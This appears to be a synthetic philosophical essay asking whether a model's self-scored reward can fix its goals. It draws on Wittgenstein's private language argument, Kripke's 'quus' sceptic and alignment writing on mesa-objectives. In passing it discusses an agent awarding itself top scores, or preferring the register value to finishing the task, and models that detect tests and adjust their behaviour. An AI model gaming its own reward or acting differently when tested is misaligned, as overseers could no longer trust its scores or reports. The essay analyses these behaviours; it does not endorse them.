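# Can a model's self-assessed reward or success criterion ground its own goals?

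## What it would take for a self-scored criterion to set a goal

A self-assessed success criterion is a standard that a system uses to judge whether it has done its own work well. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use one. A program built around a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) finishes a task, grades the result, and uses the grade to choose between drafts or to change how it behaves next time. People naturally say that such a program is trying to do the task well. If the program alone decides what counts as doing it well, can its decision make it true that it is trying to do one thing rather than another? This is partly a question for engineering and partly one for the philosophy of mind and language.

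*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) defines "self-derived verification" as scoring work with a check that comes from the agent's own model or past attempts. Designers use it mainly because nothing else scores the outcome, or because an outside check returns only one verdict for a long stretch of work. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in which an Actor does the task and an Evaluator judges it. Both change during a single task without outside feedback, while the underlying model stays fixed.

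### An agent with a register

A simpler agent might summarise reports. After each summary, it writes a number between 0 and 1 in an internal register, a small piece of memory reserved for this purpose. This number is the only mark the summary receives. A learning procedure reads it and makes the agent more likely to produce similar work after a high number and less likely after a low one.

The number in the register serves as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns through trial and feedback. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, illustrates this with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can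 and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. The aim of learning is a large total reward, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards up to the last step. The robot's policy maps situations to actions, for instance "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". The summariser's policy maps reports to summaries, and in some designs it also produces the scores.

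A success criterion can differ from the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which describes a training method that uses checklists, gives the example of an instruction with three requirements, one of which is to avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets only two of them has, strictly speaking, failed the instruction, but it still earns a reward of 2/3 because partial credit gives the learning procedure a signal to learn from.

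That leaves the goal, which is what the agent is trying to bring about. There are good reasons to distinguish goals from reward. Under the textbook's "reward hypothesis", everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected total reward. If that were true by definition, the register would determine the summariser's goal. But *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward, by definition, only strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that receives reward for putting trash in a bin may acquire trash-seeking habits that involve no thought of reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds a mathematical limit. Some ways of dividing all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones correspond to no reward function of the ordinary kind, which depends only on the latest state.

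The textbook also has a rule about the boundary between an agent and its environment, and the summariser fits it badly. Rewards may arise inside a robot's or an animal's body, but they count as external because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, so the agent may still know exactly how its reward is produced. Slides for Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* set two requirements: a goal must lie outside the agent's direct control, and the agent must be able to measure success. An agent that records its own score can easily meet the second requirement, but whether it meets the first depends on how the score is produced. If a fixed routine computes the score from the text of the summary, the agent cannot set it at will, although it can look for texts that the routine scores highly. If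 the trainable policy that writes the summary also writes the score, nothing prevents the agent from giving itself a 1.

### Four things people call the agent's goal

An engineer who had to name the summariser's goal could give four different answers without saying anything false.

One candidate for the model's goal is what its designers trained it for, which here is high numbers in the register. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the base objective and distinguishes it from anything the trained system itself pursues. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which somebody designed to keep water in the bottle but which isn't trying to do anything.

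The engineer might instead look inside the system for a representation of an aim. Some systems search possible outputs for ones that score well on an internal objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-objective. In an agent built around a language model, the representation can be a line of English. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simulated town whose inhabitants have plain-text descriptions that include their goals. One inhabitant had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the program passed that goal to the part of the agent that makes plans. The summariser could likewise include the line "produce accurate summaries".

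Or the engineer might ignore the agent's internal workings and ask what it would do across many circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner meets this definition, since it went round the whole town inviting people. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the aim that a system's conduct appears to serve, and they warn that such aims are easy to attribute, since even a bottle cap is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing an aim is more informative when it is tested in changed circumstances. Abel and Ho mention the classic animal experiment in which the water in a maze moves to a new place. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot gives evidence of a goal, while one that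 keeps running there appears to be acting out of habit.

The last consideration is what the agent says it wants. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) treats as contested whether models are inclined to report their inner states accurately. Training may encourage evasive replies, a model can sometimes detect a test and adjust its behavior, and a model trained to be helpful may echo what the user seems to prefer.

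The four can diverge in a single agent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Put among blue doors and red objects, it may go to the red objects. Its designers trained it to reach doors, it is disposed to reach red things, and if it could talk, it might well say its goal was to reach doors. The word "goal" is best kept for what an agent is trying to bring about. Its training and statements are then relevant to its goal but don't constitute it. Philosophers disagree about how much having a goal depends on an agent's representations and how much on its dispositions.

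### Three degrees of privacy

"Only the system can check" also covers several situations. In the mildest, the system does the scoring, but a person with the report could score the summary too, and might disagree. The survey of self-evolving agents lists systems in which the policy's own model grades chat replies or mathematics answers. It also lists the references for judging those grades, which are human rankings for the chat replies and a hidden answer key for the mathematics.

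A score may also be hidden in practice because it sits in a model's internal activity, which users don't see but people with the right tools can. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a language model, that signals being on the right track partway through an answer. The researchers located it by having the model guess a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", from yes-or-no feedback, and they could then steer the activity along it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate valid conclusions from sabotaged ones, scoring 0.96 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

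Privacy in principle is a much stronger condition, which requires that nobody but the system could check, however good their instruments. A diary in a personal cipher does not qualify, since somebody could decipher it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* contrasts such codes with a language whose words depend on things that others necessarily cannot reach, which is the target of Wittgenstein's argument against a private standard. A number in a computer's memory is not private in principle either, because anyone with access to the machine can copy it. The standard behind the number is a better candidate, because someone who reads 0.8 in the register has not yet learned what the 0.8 measures. Analyzing the agent's computations might reveal the standard, or present tools may be too crude, but the standard is private in principle only if no tool could ever reveal it.

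Whether a score is private is separate from whether it has authority over what counts as success. If the engineer put the register on a public screen and declared that a summary succeeds exactly when the screen shows more than 0.5, everybody could read the verdict. They still couldn't find it mistaken, because the number on the screen would define success.

### Two demands on a standard

To ground a goal is to make it have one content rather than another. Anything that grounds the summariser's goal has to meet two demands. The more basic is that it must be possible to miss the standard, and the public screen fails this demand. Intentions and desires share this feature with goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of a person who intends to see a Sartre play on Wednesday, an intention that accords with going to the theatre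 but not with staying at home to grade exams. If every outcome accorded with the intention, the person would not be intending anything. The same is true of verdicts. According to the encyclopedia's article on private language, a statement can be true or false only if the source of its meaning is distinct from the source of its truth. A score of 0.9 therefore cannot be a report of success if it also has to define success.

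The standard must also be one particular standard rather than another. For words, the fact that gives a word its meaning must determine which cases the word correctly applies to, which the article on rule-following calls the extensionality condition. For goals, the corresponding problem is which facts make a rule one rule and not another. A number alone does not settle this. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing until something ties it to preferences over behaviour. Replacing any utility function *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, leaves every preference unchanged. For example, multiplying the summariser's scores by 10 and adding 3 makes them run from 3 to 13 but does not change how any pair of summaries is ranked.

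Suppose first that the policy writes the score itself, and that we stipulate that a summary is exactly as good as its score. This score meets neither demand. It can't be wrong, and it doesn't select any standard, since a policy that wrote 1 after every summary and a policy that wrote 1 only after short ones would both be infallible.

Suppose a human editor has marked a thousand summaries, and the agent's score counts as wrong when it differs from the editor's mark. Suppose also that every finding in the thousand reports had its own heading, so the summaries that covered every finding were exactly the ones that mentioned every heading. "Cover the findings" and "mention the headings" then both fit all the marks. The agent can still make errors, since a score of 1 for a blank page is wrong on either reading. But when a report has a finding without a heading, the two readings conflict, as in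 the case of the red doors, and nothing in the register or the marks supports one over the other.

Finally, suppose the editor lists the findings of each report before the agent starts, and the correct score is the share of listed findings that the summary states. If the list has three findings and the summary states two, the correct score is 2/3. The agent still does all the scoring, but if it writes 1, the list makes that a mistake. A sceptic can still ask what fixes the meaning of "states", but for practical purposes this score meets both demands because it depends on a list the agent did not write.

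Even so, a definite criterion is not yet the agent's goal. Turner's essay has a test for the difference, a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. An agent that reliably gave up a complete summary for a 1 in the register would be pursuing the 1. That goal is definite, and the agent could fail at it, for instance if the memory were faulty. But the pattern of the agent's choices would make the 1 its goal, and the verdict in the register would do nothing to establish that.

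### Making it so and showing that it is so

A model's score for its own work might set its goal, as the fall of an auctioneer's hammer makes a sale, or it might only be evidence of the goal, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Much confusion about self-scoring comes from assuming that the score sets the goal when the facts support only treating it as evidence.

The philosopher Saul Kripke, in his reading of Wittgenstein, used an imaginary sceptic to separate the question of what determines a speaker's meaning from the question of how anyone could know it. The sceptic grants the speaker perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about his own mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that he meant one thing by a word and not another. Better instruments would not answer the sceptic, who has already granted access to all the facts. Conversely,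 an agent might have a definite goal that nobody ever identifies.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, applies the distinction to reward in natural agents. Theorists treat reward both as the signal that drives learning and as what the agent is after, and he separates these roles. In a standard learning rule, an estimate of value *V* shifts by δ = [*r* + *V*(*s*′)] − *V*(*s*), where *r* is the reward, *s* the present situation and *s*′ the next one. If a mouse that expects nothing hears a sound and then gets cheese (*r* = 1), δ is 1 and the sound comes to predict value. De Font-Reaulx takes *r* to be evidence about a further quantity, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance without being what the perception of distance is about. On this view, reward that an agent produces for itself is like an optical illusion, to be discounted once the agent knows its source.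 The evidence can also be consistently misleading, so that if the target is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, learning does not converge on the target.

If the register is evidence of success, a 1 after the summariser writes a bad summary is a misreading, whereas if the register constitutes success, any summary that gets a 1 is good. But the view does not explain what fixes the target. In the formal version, a hidden parameter fixes it by assumption, so de Font-Reaulx explains how a signal could inform an agent about a goal it already has.

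### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Only philosophical argument addresses grounding directly. It can show that a supposed standard could not be one, however the system is built, but it cannot show how a particular machine works. Researchers use mathematical models to derive what follows when an agent computes its own reward or can alter it. These models usually assume what the agent maximises, so their results depend on an answer to the question at issue. In a training experiment, researchers can let a model learn from its own scores and compare those scores with independently established correct answers. This tests whether the scores are accurate, but it doesn't show what the model is trying to do.

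Experiments on self-report compare a model's statements with its inner states or its choices. Even a statement that seems frank needs interpreting. On his site turntrout, Turner lists four ways to read it when a model writes that some step will get higher reward: the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from texts about AI, reasoning about reward as a means to something else, or caring about reward for its own sake.

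Observing deployed systems is realistic but has a similar weakness, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which a system still succeeds about half the time. This measures agency through performance without defining what a goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because behavioural measures depend on a prior definition of goals and agents, and probes of internal states depend on how one interprets those states. That conclusion seems too quick, since thermometers also depend on theory and we still treat temperature as objective. Goals present a further problem because rival definitions can assign different goals to the same system, and researchers have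 not yet agreed on a definition.

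## Wittgenstein's argument against a private standard

The best-known argument that a supposed standard might be no standard at all comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which uses the example of a man keeping a diary. In remarks 243 to 271, Wittgenstein asks whether a person could have a language that nobody else could possibly understand. Most readers take him to argue that this is impossible, because the supposed speaker would not understand it either. If that is right, a person can go through the motions of judging without judging anything, and the same might be true of an agent that scores its own work.

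### What would make a language private

Wittgenstein begins by imagining people who speak only in monologue. They give themselves orders and obey them, or blame themselves when they fail. An explorer who watched and listened might manage to translate their language and then predict what they would do, since he would overhear their decisions. Their language isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, even though they use it only to talk to themselves. The words of a private language would refer to what only the speaker can know, his immediate sensations.

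Ordinary talk about pain does not fit this definition. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use in place of the cry. The word "pain" is therefore tied from the start to something other people can see and hear. In remark 246, Wittgenstein says that other people very often know whether I am in pain, in the normal sense of "know", and so rejects the idea that only I can know it. In remark 253, he recalls a man who struck himself on the breast during a discussion and insisted that another person couldn't have *this* pain. Wittgenstein answers that stressing the word "this" does not define what would make two pains the same.

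In a private language, a word for a sensation would have no connection to outward signs such as groans and grimaces. In remark 257, Wittgenstein imagines a child who never shows these signs, but who is a genius and invents his own name for toothache. If I point at a cup and say a new word, I may be naming the cup, its colour or its shape, and you will understand me only if you already know which kind of word to expect. Naming requires a good deal of such background, and the child has none of it.

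### The diary

In remark 258, Wittgenstein sets this difficulty aside and imagines the private speaker trying to keep a record of a certain sensation. The speaker associates the sensation with the sign "S" and writes "S" in a calendar on every day that he has it. He can't define "S" in words, because other people could learn any definition he could express. He tries instead to define it by pointing, as one might teach "red" by pointing at a tomato. The pointing has to be inward, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign.

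Wittgenstein asks what this ceremony is for. A definition is supposed to establish what a sign means. The diarist answers that by concentrating he commits the connection between sign and sensation to memory. But that can only mean that he will remember the connection *correctly* in future, and nothing in his situation settles what remembering it correctly would be. He would like to say that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct". In that case, Wittgenstein concludes, we can't talk about "correct" here at all. (The older English translation of *Philosophical Investigations* has "right" for "correct", which is why philosophers often discuss the passage in terms of what seems right being right.)

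The argument is compressed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expands it by considering what "S" means the next time the diarist writes it. Suppose he held his ceremony on Monday and writes "S" again on Thursday. He might say that he means the sort of sensation he is having now. Then Thursday's entry can't be false, because the same sensation supplies both what the entry means and what makes it true. Or he might say that he means the sort of sensation he named on Monday. That would help if Monday's ceremony had picked out a sort, but any two sensations are alike in some respects and different in others. If Monday's was a dull itch in the left arm and Thursday's is a dull itch in the right, the ceremony doesn't settle whether Thursday's is an S, and it wouldn't have done so even if he had concentrated harder.

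Even that example allows the diarist too much, because "itch" and "arm" are words that everyone shares. In remark 261, Wittgenstein makes the same objection to "sensation". He adds that the diarist can't fall back on saying that he at least has *something* when he writes "S", because "has" and "something" also belong to the common language, so the diarist ends up wanting to make an inarticulate noise.

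### A timetable, a newspaper and a manometer

The diarist cannot confirm one memory by consulting another. In remark 265, Wittgenstein describes a man who is unsure when his train leaves, so he recalls how the timetable page looked. This can work because there is a printed page that his mental picture may or may not match. If nothing could show the picture to be right or wrong, it could not confirm anything. Wittgenstein compares relying on such a picture to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. A second copy may reveal a smudge in the first, but any false story will appear in both. The diarist has no equivalent of the printed page, and only his impression of remembering suggests that there ever was one.

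Wittgenstein makes a similar point with two further comparisons. A person can look at a clock to see what time it is, or move its hands until their position seems right, and the dial may look the same either way. An engineer who imagines a bridge can also imagine testing the strength of its materials. He has then imagined justifying its dimensions, and Wittgenstein asks whether we would also say that he had justified the dimensions he imagined.

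In remark 270 Wittgenstein gives "S" a use. The diarist discovers that whenever he has the sensation, a manometer (a pressure gauge) shows that his blood pressure is rising. From then on he can report a rise without the instrument. It no longer matters whether he has recognised the sensation correctly, because his reports could still be good even if he regularly got it wrong. Wittgenstein concludes that the supposed mistake was only a show, like a knob that looks as if it adjusts a machine but isn't connected to anything. The encyclopedia's article explains that "S" now has a meaning, but a public one. For all we know from the diarist's use of it, "S" might simply mean "blood pressure rising".

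*Last Rites for the Private Language Argument* (2017) argues that this is absurd. A man who was very bad at identifying his sensations should make bad predictions. His errors could stay hidden only if the relation between his sensations and the public world kept changing in just the way needed to hide them, which would violate the principle that like causes have like effects. This is a fair point about nervous systems, but it does little to help the private diarist. If mixing up his sensations would spoil his predictions, the manometer can reveal the mix-up, so "S" has a public test. Only a mistake that made no difference to anything would be private in the required sense, and the objection gives us no reason to believe such mistakes exist.

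### Is the argument about memory?

Philosophers still disagree about what the argument is and whether it succeeds. *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* (Law, 2025) offers three interpretations. For a long time, the usual interpretation was that the argument is about the fallibility of memory. The diarist must write "S" only when he has the sensation, but he has only his memory to go on. The encyclopedia's article quotes Anthony Kenny's description of the stalemate that followed. Critics answered that memory is just as fallible for people who speak English. Wittgenstein's defenders replied that other people can correct mistakes about public objects, and the critics then denied that a statement has to be correctable to be true.

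Doubts about memory would undermine public language as well as private, so the critics would be right if the argument rested on them. But the diarist has to remember the connection between "S" and its meaning, and whether he will always recognise the sensation when it returns is a separate matter. Kenny was the first to point this out, although his own version still depended on the chance that the diarist might misremember his definition. The encyclopedia's article adds that a memory, accurate or not, has to be of something that existed independently of the remembering. You can forget where you parked the car only if you parked it somewhere. On Monday the diarist only concentrated on a sensation and wrote down a letter, so even a perfect memory of that day would not give him a meaning for "S".

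The argument then depends on whether the ceremony could have established a use for the sign. *Triangulation and the Private Language Argument* discusses Stroud and McGinn's reading, on which it could not, because inner pointing fails to specify what *type* of episode the diarist is pointing to. The paper objects that leaving the type unspoken can be harmless. That must be right in ordinary life, since parents who point at a dog rarely add that they mean the kind of animal and not its colour. They can leave this out because the child already tends to group dogs much as they do, and because they will correct him when he calls a sheep a dog. A defender of the diarist would have to find something on Monday that also settled the type, and it is hard to see what that could be when the diarist has only the sensation and the sign.

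### Does it assume that meaning requires checking?

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a different objection in her 1964 paper "Private Languages". She held that the argument, as Norman Malcolm had presented it in an influential review of Wittgenstein's book, depended on the verification principle, the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if somebody could find out whether it is true. Most philosophers had given up that doctrine by then. The objection is natural, because Wittgenstein does complain in the crucial sentence of remark 258 that the diarist has no *criterion* of correctness, and my being unable to tell whether I have used a word correctly doesn't show whether I have.

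There is some evidence that Wittgenstein rejected the doctrine. The biographer Lytton Strachey described Queen Victoria's dying thoughts, which nobody could check. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, cites Peter Geach's report of lectures from 1946–47, in which Wittgenstein expressly denied that such a description is meaningless because it is unverifiable. On this view, the description gets its meaning from the wider practice of describing people's thoughts, much as a chess move worked out on a scrap of paper gets its significance from the practice of playing chess. Notes by other students are less clear. In one set, he asks what sense the description could have if Strachey "could not conceivably know". Even if Wittgenstein rejected the doctrine, his argument may still depend on it.

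The argument of remark 258 needs the claim that nothing apart from the diarist's impressions could make a diary entry right or wrong. It can allow that a guess about the number of coins in a sunken chest is right or wrong even if nobody ever finds the chest, because the coins are there. Whether the diary differs from the chest in this way is open to dispute. Someone who believes that sensations fall into natural kinds, whatever anyone says about them, will think that there was always something besides the diarist's impressions to make the entries right or wrong, and the remark alone does not refute him. He still has to explain how the ceremony attached "S" to one kind and not to another.

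Wittgenstein's central claim is that if seeming correct is all there is to being correct, nothing counts as a mistake. This claim holds whether or not meaning requires verification, and it is much easier to defend than his conclusion about sensations. Only this part of the argument is needed for the case of the self-scoring agent.

### Speakers on their own

The debate over these remarks began in 1954, when A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees took opposite sides in a symposium called "Can There Be a Private Language?" Ayer imagined a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone on his island since infancy. He thought this man could invent words for the birds and plants around him, and then for his own sensations too. Rhees replied that a solitary creature might repeatedly make the same mark in the same circumstances without following any rule. Someone who follows a rule must be able to get it wrong, and Rhees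 thought this depended on a way of using words that people share.

The example of Crusoe counts against Wittgenstein only if Wittgenstein meant to rule out such a speaker. Otálora, in *Wittgenstein vs. Ayer acerca del lenguaje privado*, argues that the example leaves the argument intact, and there are good reasons to agree. The people in remark 243 who speak only in monologue resemble Crusoe, and Wittgenstein allows that an explorer might translate them. *Private Language Problem* separates the claim that nobody can have words for things that others *could not* know from claims about speakers who live alone. The first claim allows words for things that only one person happens to know, such as Crusoe's birds. If he calls a gull by the word he uses for terns, the bird is still a gull, although nobody on the island can tell him so. Rhees goes further than this, towards the view Kripke found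 in Wittgenstein, that a rule requires an actual community.

Ayer's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that every check ends in an act of recognition that nobody checks. A traveller who consults the printed timetable still has to recognise the figures on the page, and if he isn't entitled to trust himself to do that, no test can be completed. If every recognition needed an independent check before it could count as correct, we would need infinitely many checks, and public words would be no better off than private ones. *Last Rites* likewise argues that one approach to Wittgenstein's target leads to an infinite regress.

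Ayer is right that checking has to stop somewhere. This is a real problem for anyone who thinks that a diary entry is meaningless because nobody has confirmed it, but it is less of a problem if the independent standard is the printed timetable itself. A traveller who misreads 9.40 as 9.10 has misread it whether or not anyone ever looks again, because his recognition doesn't decide what is printed there.

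Simon Blackburn's "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) disputes the idea that a community can supply a standard that an individual lacks. Blackburn argued that the members of a community are related to one another much as the momentary stages of a single person are. If people in a group can treat one another as liable to error, and so as answering to a common rule, a person can take the same attitude to his own earlier and later judgements. Someone might notice that the sensation he calls "S" nearly always comes before another that he calls "T", and decide on a day when no "T" followed that he had misapplied "S".

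This seems to work as an objection to the community view. If a lone judgement of "S" has nothing to be right about, it is not clear how adding more judges of the same sort would help. But the objection does not show that the diarist had a standard. When he crosses out an "S" because no "T" followed, he assumes that he has used "T" consistently, and his only evidence for that is more entries of the same kind. Unless the pattern in the diary reflects something that is true whatever he writes, he is only making his entries agree with each other.

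### A machine's inner code

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking is computation in an inner code that nobody speaks. He compared it to a computer's machine code. A program called a compiler translates what a programmer writes into instructions that the processor carries out. The processor doesn't need another dictionary to interpret those instructions, because it is built to respond to each of them in a certain way. An inner code in the brain might work the same way, without anyone having learned it or being able to check it. Fodor replied to Wittgenstein that a system has to use a code's terms consistently to compute with it, but doesn't have to be able to find out whether it does.

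He was right on the last point. But machine code isn't a private language, because engineers can read it and see what each instruction does. The encyclopedia's article also notes that the terms of Fodor's code are supposed to refer to public objects. That puts the code outside Wittgenstein's definition of a private language and raises the question of what enables the terms to refer to those objects.

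Consistency does not establish that a machine is correct, because a machine can be consistently wrong. Some early Pentium processors gave the same slightly inaccurate answers to certain divisions every time, because a table built into the chip lacked a few entries. These answers were errors because the chip was meant to follow arithmetic, and they differed from the arithmetically correct ones. If Intel had defined the correct result as whatever the chip returned, there would have been no error to fix. Fodor's machine shows that a standard can operate without an inspector, but it doesn't show that a standard can consist of the machine's own output.

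### False, or nothing at all

Malcolm read Wittgenstein as supposing that there is a private language and then deducing that it wouldn't be a language, which makes private language a hypothesis that turns out to be false. Munz follows readers who think this gives the idea too much credit. One of them, Barry Stroud, denies that Wittgenstein was trying to prove a thesis of this kind. Another, Cora Diamond, holds that a sentence is nonsense only because someone has failed to give some part of it a meaning, never because of what its words would have to mean. On this view, "private language" is a phrase we have put together and only seem to know how to apply, rather than a description of some definite thing beyond our powers.

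Wittgenstein gives a good example of this kind of seeming in remark 350. We know what it means to say that it is five o'clock here, so we may think we also know what it means to say that it is five o'clock on the sun, namely that it is the same time there as here. But nobody has said when we are to call the time on the sun the same as the time here, and repeating the word "same" does not help.

According to the encyclopedia's article, one need not choose between the two readings. The remarks can be read as repeated, failed attempts to describe circumstances in which we would say that someone spoke a private language. Wittgenstein was wary of drawing a sharp line between falsehood and nonsense. Still, the nonsense reading better describes what goes wrong when somebody asks for an agent whose own verdict is all that makes its work good. Such an agent is easy to build, since all it has to do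 is write numbers, but we haven't said what "good" means here beyond having received a high number.

### What the register answers to

The summariser's register can be inspected, so its scores are not private in principle, and the conclusion about private language, taken strictly, does not apply to them. Wittgenstein also objects in remark 260 that a note has a function and the diarist's "S" so far has none. The scores do have a function, because the learning procedure reads the register and changes what the agent does next.

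In Wittgenstein's manometer example, the diarist uses "S" to announce rises in his blood pressure, so the sign is about his blood pressure. This suggests that if the only use of a 1 in the register is to make similar summaries more likely, the 1 means something like "more of this". It then has a real use, but it doesn't describe the summary, and a poor summary doesn't make it false. For the 1 to mean that the summary is complete, it would have to be wrong when something is missing.

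Whether the score could be wrong depends on what we mean by calling it the only thing that counts. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of game in which the scorer's ruling is final. In an ordinary game, the scorer tries to apply a rule about what counts as a goal, and his mistakes stand because nobody may overrule him. In a game Hart called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says it is. The players may be able to predict his rulings, but he has no rule to misapply.

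Many self-scoring agents could be playing the ordinary game. If a summariser is instructed to score the share of a report's findings that its summary covers, and nobody ever audits the scores, its verdict is final. But if it gives itself a 1 for covering half the findings, that is still a mistake, just as it would be if an editor had listed the findings beforehand, even though nobody will correct the score and training will reinforce it. If a summary succeeds solely because the agent scored it highly, however, the agent is playing scorer's discretion, and the central step of remark 258 applies even when nothing is private. Such an agent might give a summary 0.4 in March and, after more training, give the same summary 0.9 in June. Although everyone can see both scores, the question of whether it corrected an error or lowered its standards has no answer, because there was nothing for either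 score to be right about.

So secrecy is not what is wrong with a private standard. Suppose a man records the height of the tide each day in a cipher that nobody ever breaks. His notes are secret, but some of them may still be wrong, because the water did stand at a certain height. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* treats languages that merely happen to be private as further evidence that the argument of remark 258 cannot be cogent. They would be such evidence if the argument were that unchecked words mean nothing. But they do not count against the more modest claim that a verdict needs something other than itself to be right or wrong about.

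Secrecy still matters in Wittgenstein's own example. To make a sensation private in principle, one has to remove its natural expression and anything else that would let another person know of it, and what remains is too little to give the diarist an independent standard. The engineer with the public screen lost an independent standard in a different way, by declaring that the score defines success.

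Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, draws a stronger lesson from the same remarks. He holds that words have meaning only if a community of speakers can settle in public whether someone is using them correctly. He also hesitates to credit simple conversational programs with beliefs, because they cannot check their words against external reality and revise them. But he allows that a program with the right tools can, in a narrow context, fulfil its intentions and meet its goals, since it sends real emails and makes real purchases. In that example, whether the email has been sent does not depend on what the program reports or on whether a community is there to notice.

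The comparisons in remarks 265 and 267 also apply to checks that an agent might run on itself. Before giving a score, the summariser could write that it has compared the summary with the report and found nothing missing. If it made the comparison, the report had some influence on the score. If it only wrote the sentence, it is like the engineer with the imaginary bridge. Asking the same agent to score the summary three times is like buying three copies of the same newspaper to check a story. Repeated scoring may catch a slip in one of the scores, but it won't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time.

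The standard can still come from the agent itself, as long as it doesn't depend on the verdict in question. The engineers could store a copy of the agent as it was in March, and count a June score as wrong whenever it differs from the copy's score. The copy is like the printed timetable, because the agent in June can fail to match it and can discover that it has failed. But the copy itself could never be wrong by this test, and the test wouldn't show whether the copy had been scoring the summaries for their findings or for their headings.

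## Which facts make a rule one rule and not another

A stored copy of the agent, or an editor with a list, makes it possible for a score to be wrong. But any finite set of checks fits more than one standard, so something else has to determine which standard the agent is applying. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an example from arithmetic.

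### A sum and its rival

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Some numbers will always be too large for you to have added, so the choice of 57 doesn't matter.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. Kripke's sceptic replies that if you are using "plus" as you always have, you should have answered 5. She claims that you have always meant a function called quaddition:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;

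*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quaddition as well as addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but she asks what made you mean addition by "plus". Kripke calls her suggestion that you meant quaddition wild, but it is not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks only about the past because the two of you need words with settled meanings to have the argument. But if no fact made you mean addition in the past, the same is true of what you mean now.

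A success criterion can have the same kind of rival. Suppose an editor has listed the findings of a thousand reports, none longer than fifty pages, and the summariser's scores have always matched the share of listed findings that its summaries state. Call that share coverage. Now define *quoverage* as coverage for reports of up to fifty pages, and 1 for anything longer. All the summariser's past scores fit both criteria. It then summarises a sixty-page report, leaves out half the findings, and gives the summary a 1. That score is wrong if its criterion is coverage, but correct if its criterion is quoverage.

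Unlike the diarist, the summariser can make mistakes, but there are too many criteria it could be mistaken about. The editor can rule out quoverage by listing the findings of one long report, but another criterion will fit the enlarged record and diverge from coverage at five hundred pages, or next March. In general, given any finite set of scored summaries and a new summary outside it, for every number between 0 and 1 some criterion matches all the existing scores and gives the new summary that number.

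One well-chosen report can distinguish *findings* from its rival *headings*, but no set of reports can distinguish coverage from all its rivals at once. The sceptic can also ask the editor the same question, because the editor has applied the word "finding" to only a finite number of things. Her argument therefore gives no special reason to doubt machines, and an answer that works for the editor might also work for the agent.

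### Instructions

The sceptic's challenge still applies if you learned "plus" as a method rather than working out its meaning from a list of past sums. Suppose you learned to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. You have counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps if either had 57 or more marbles. If you give a rule for interpreting "count", she will reinterpret that too.

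So the summariser's instruction to score "the share of listed findings that the summary states" doesn't settle which rule it is following. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a practical version of this problem in systems trained to follow written principles. Some principles are vague or inconsistent as written. Others are well formed, but the system interprets them differently in different contexts, and that inconsistency passes into the training signal. Better drafting can remove much of this ordinary ambiguity, but it can't answer the sceptic, because every clarification adds more words that need interpreting.

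*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to the training of language models. Past use can explain why a model uses an expression correctly in situations close to its training examples, but it does not justify assuming that the expression will keep its meaning however far a situation is from those examples. That is right about the examples, but training also produces a model that responds in particular ways to inputs outside its training data.

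### What the agent would do

If anyone had asked you for 68 + 57 last year, you would have said 125, and a quadder would have said 5. According to the dispositional answer, this difference makes it true that you meant addition. The answer suits neural networks well. Once training has fixed the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), the network gives a definite probability to each score it might write for each report it can take in. Engineers can give a copy of the agent some sixty-page reports and see what it does.

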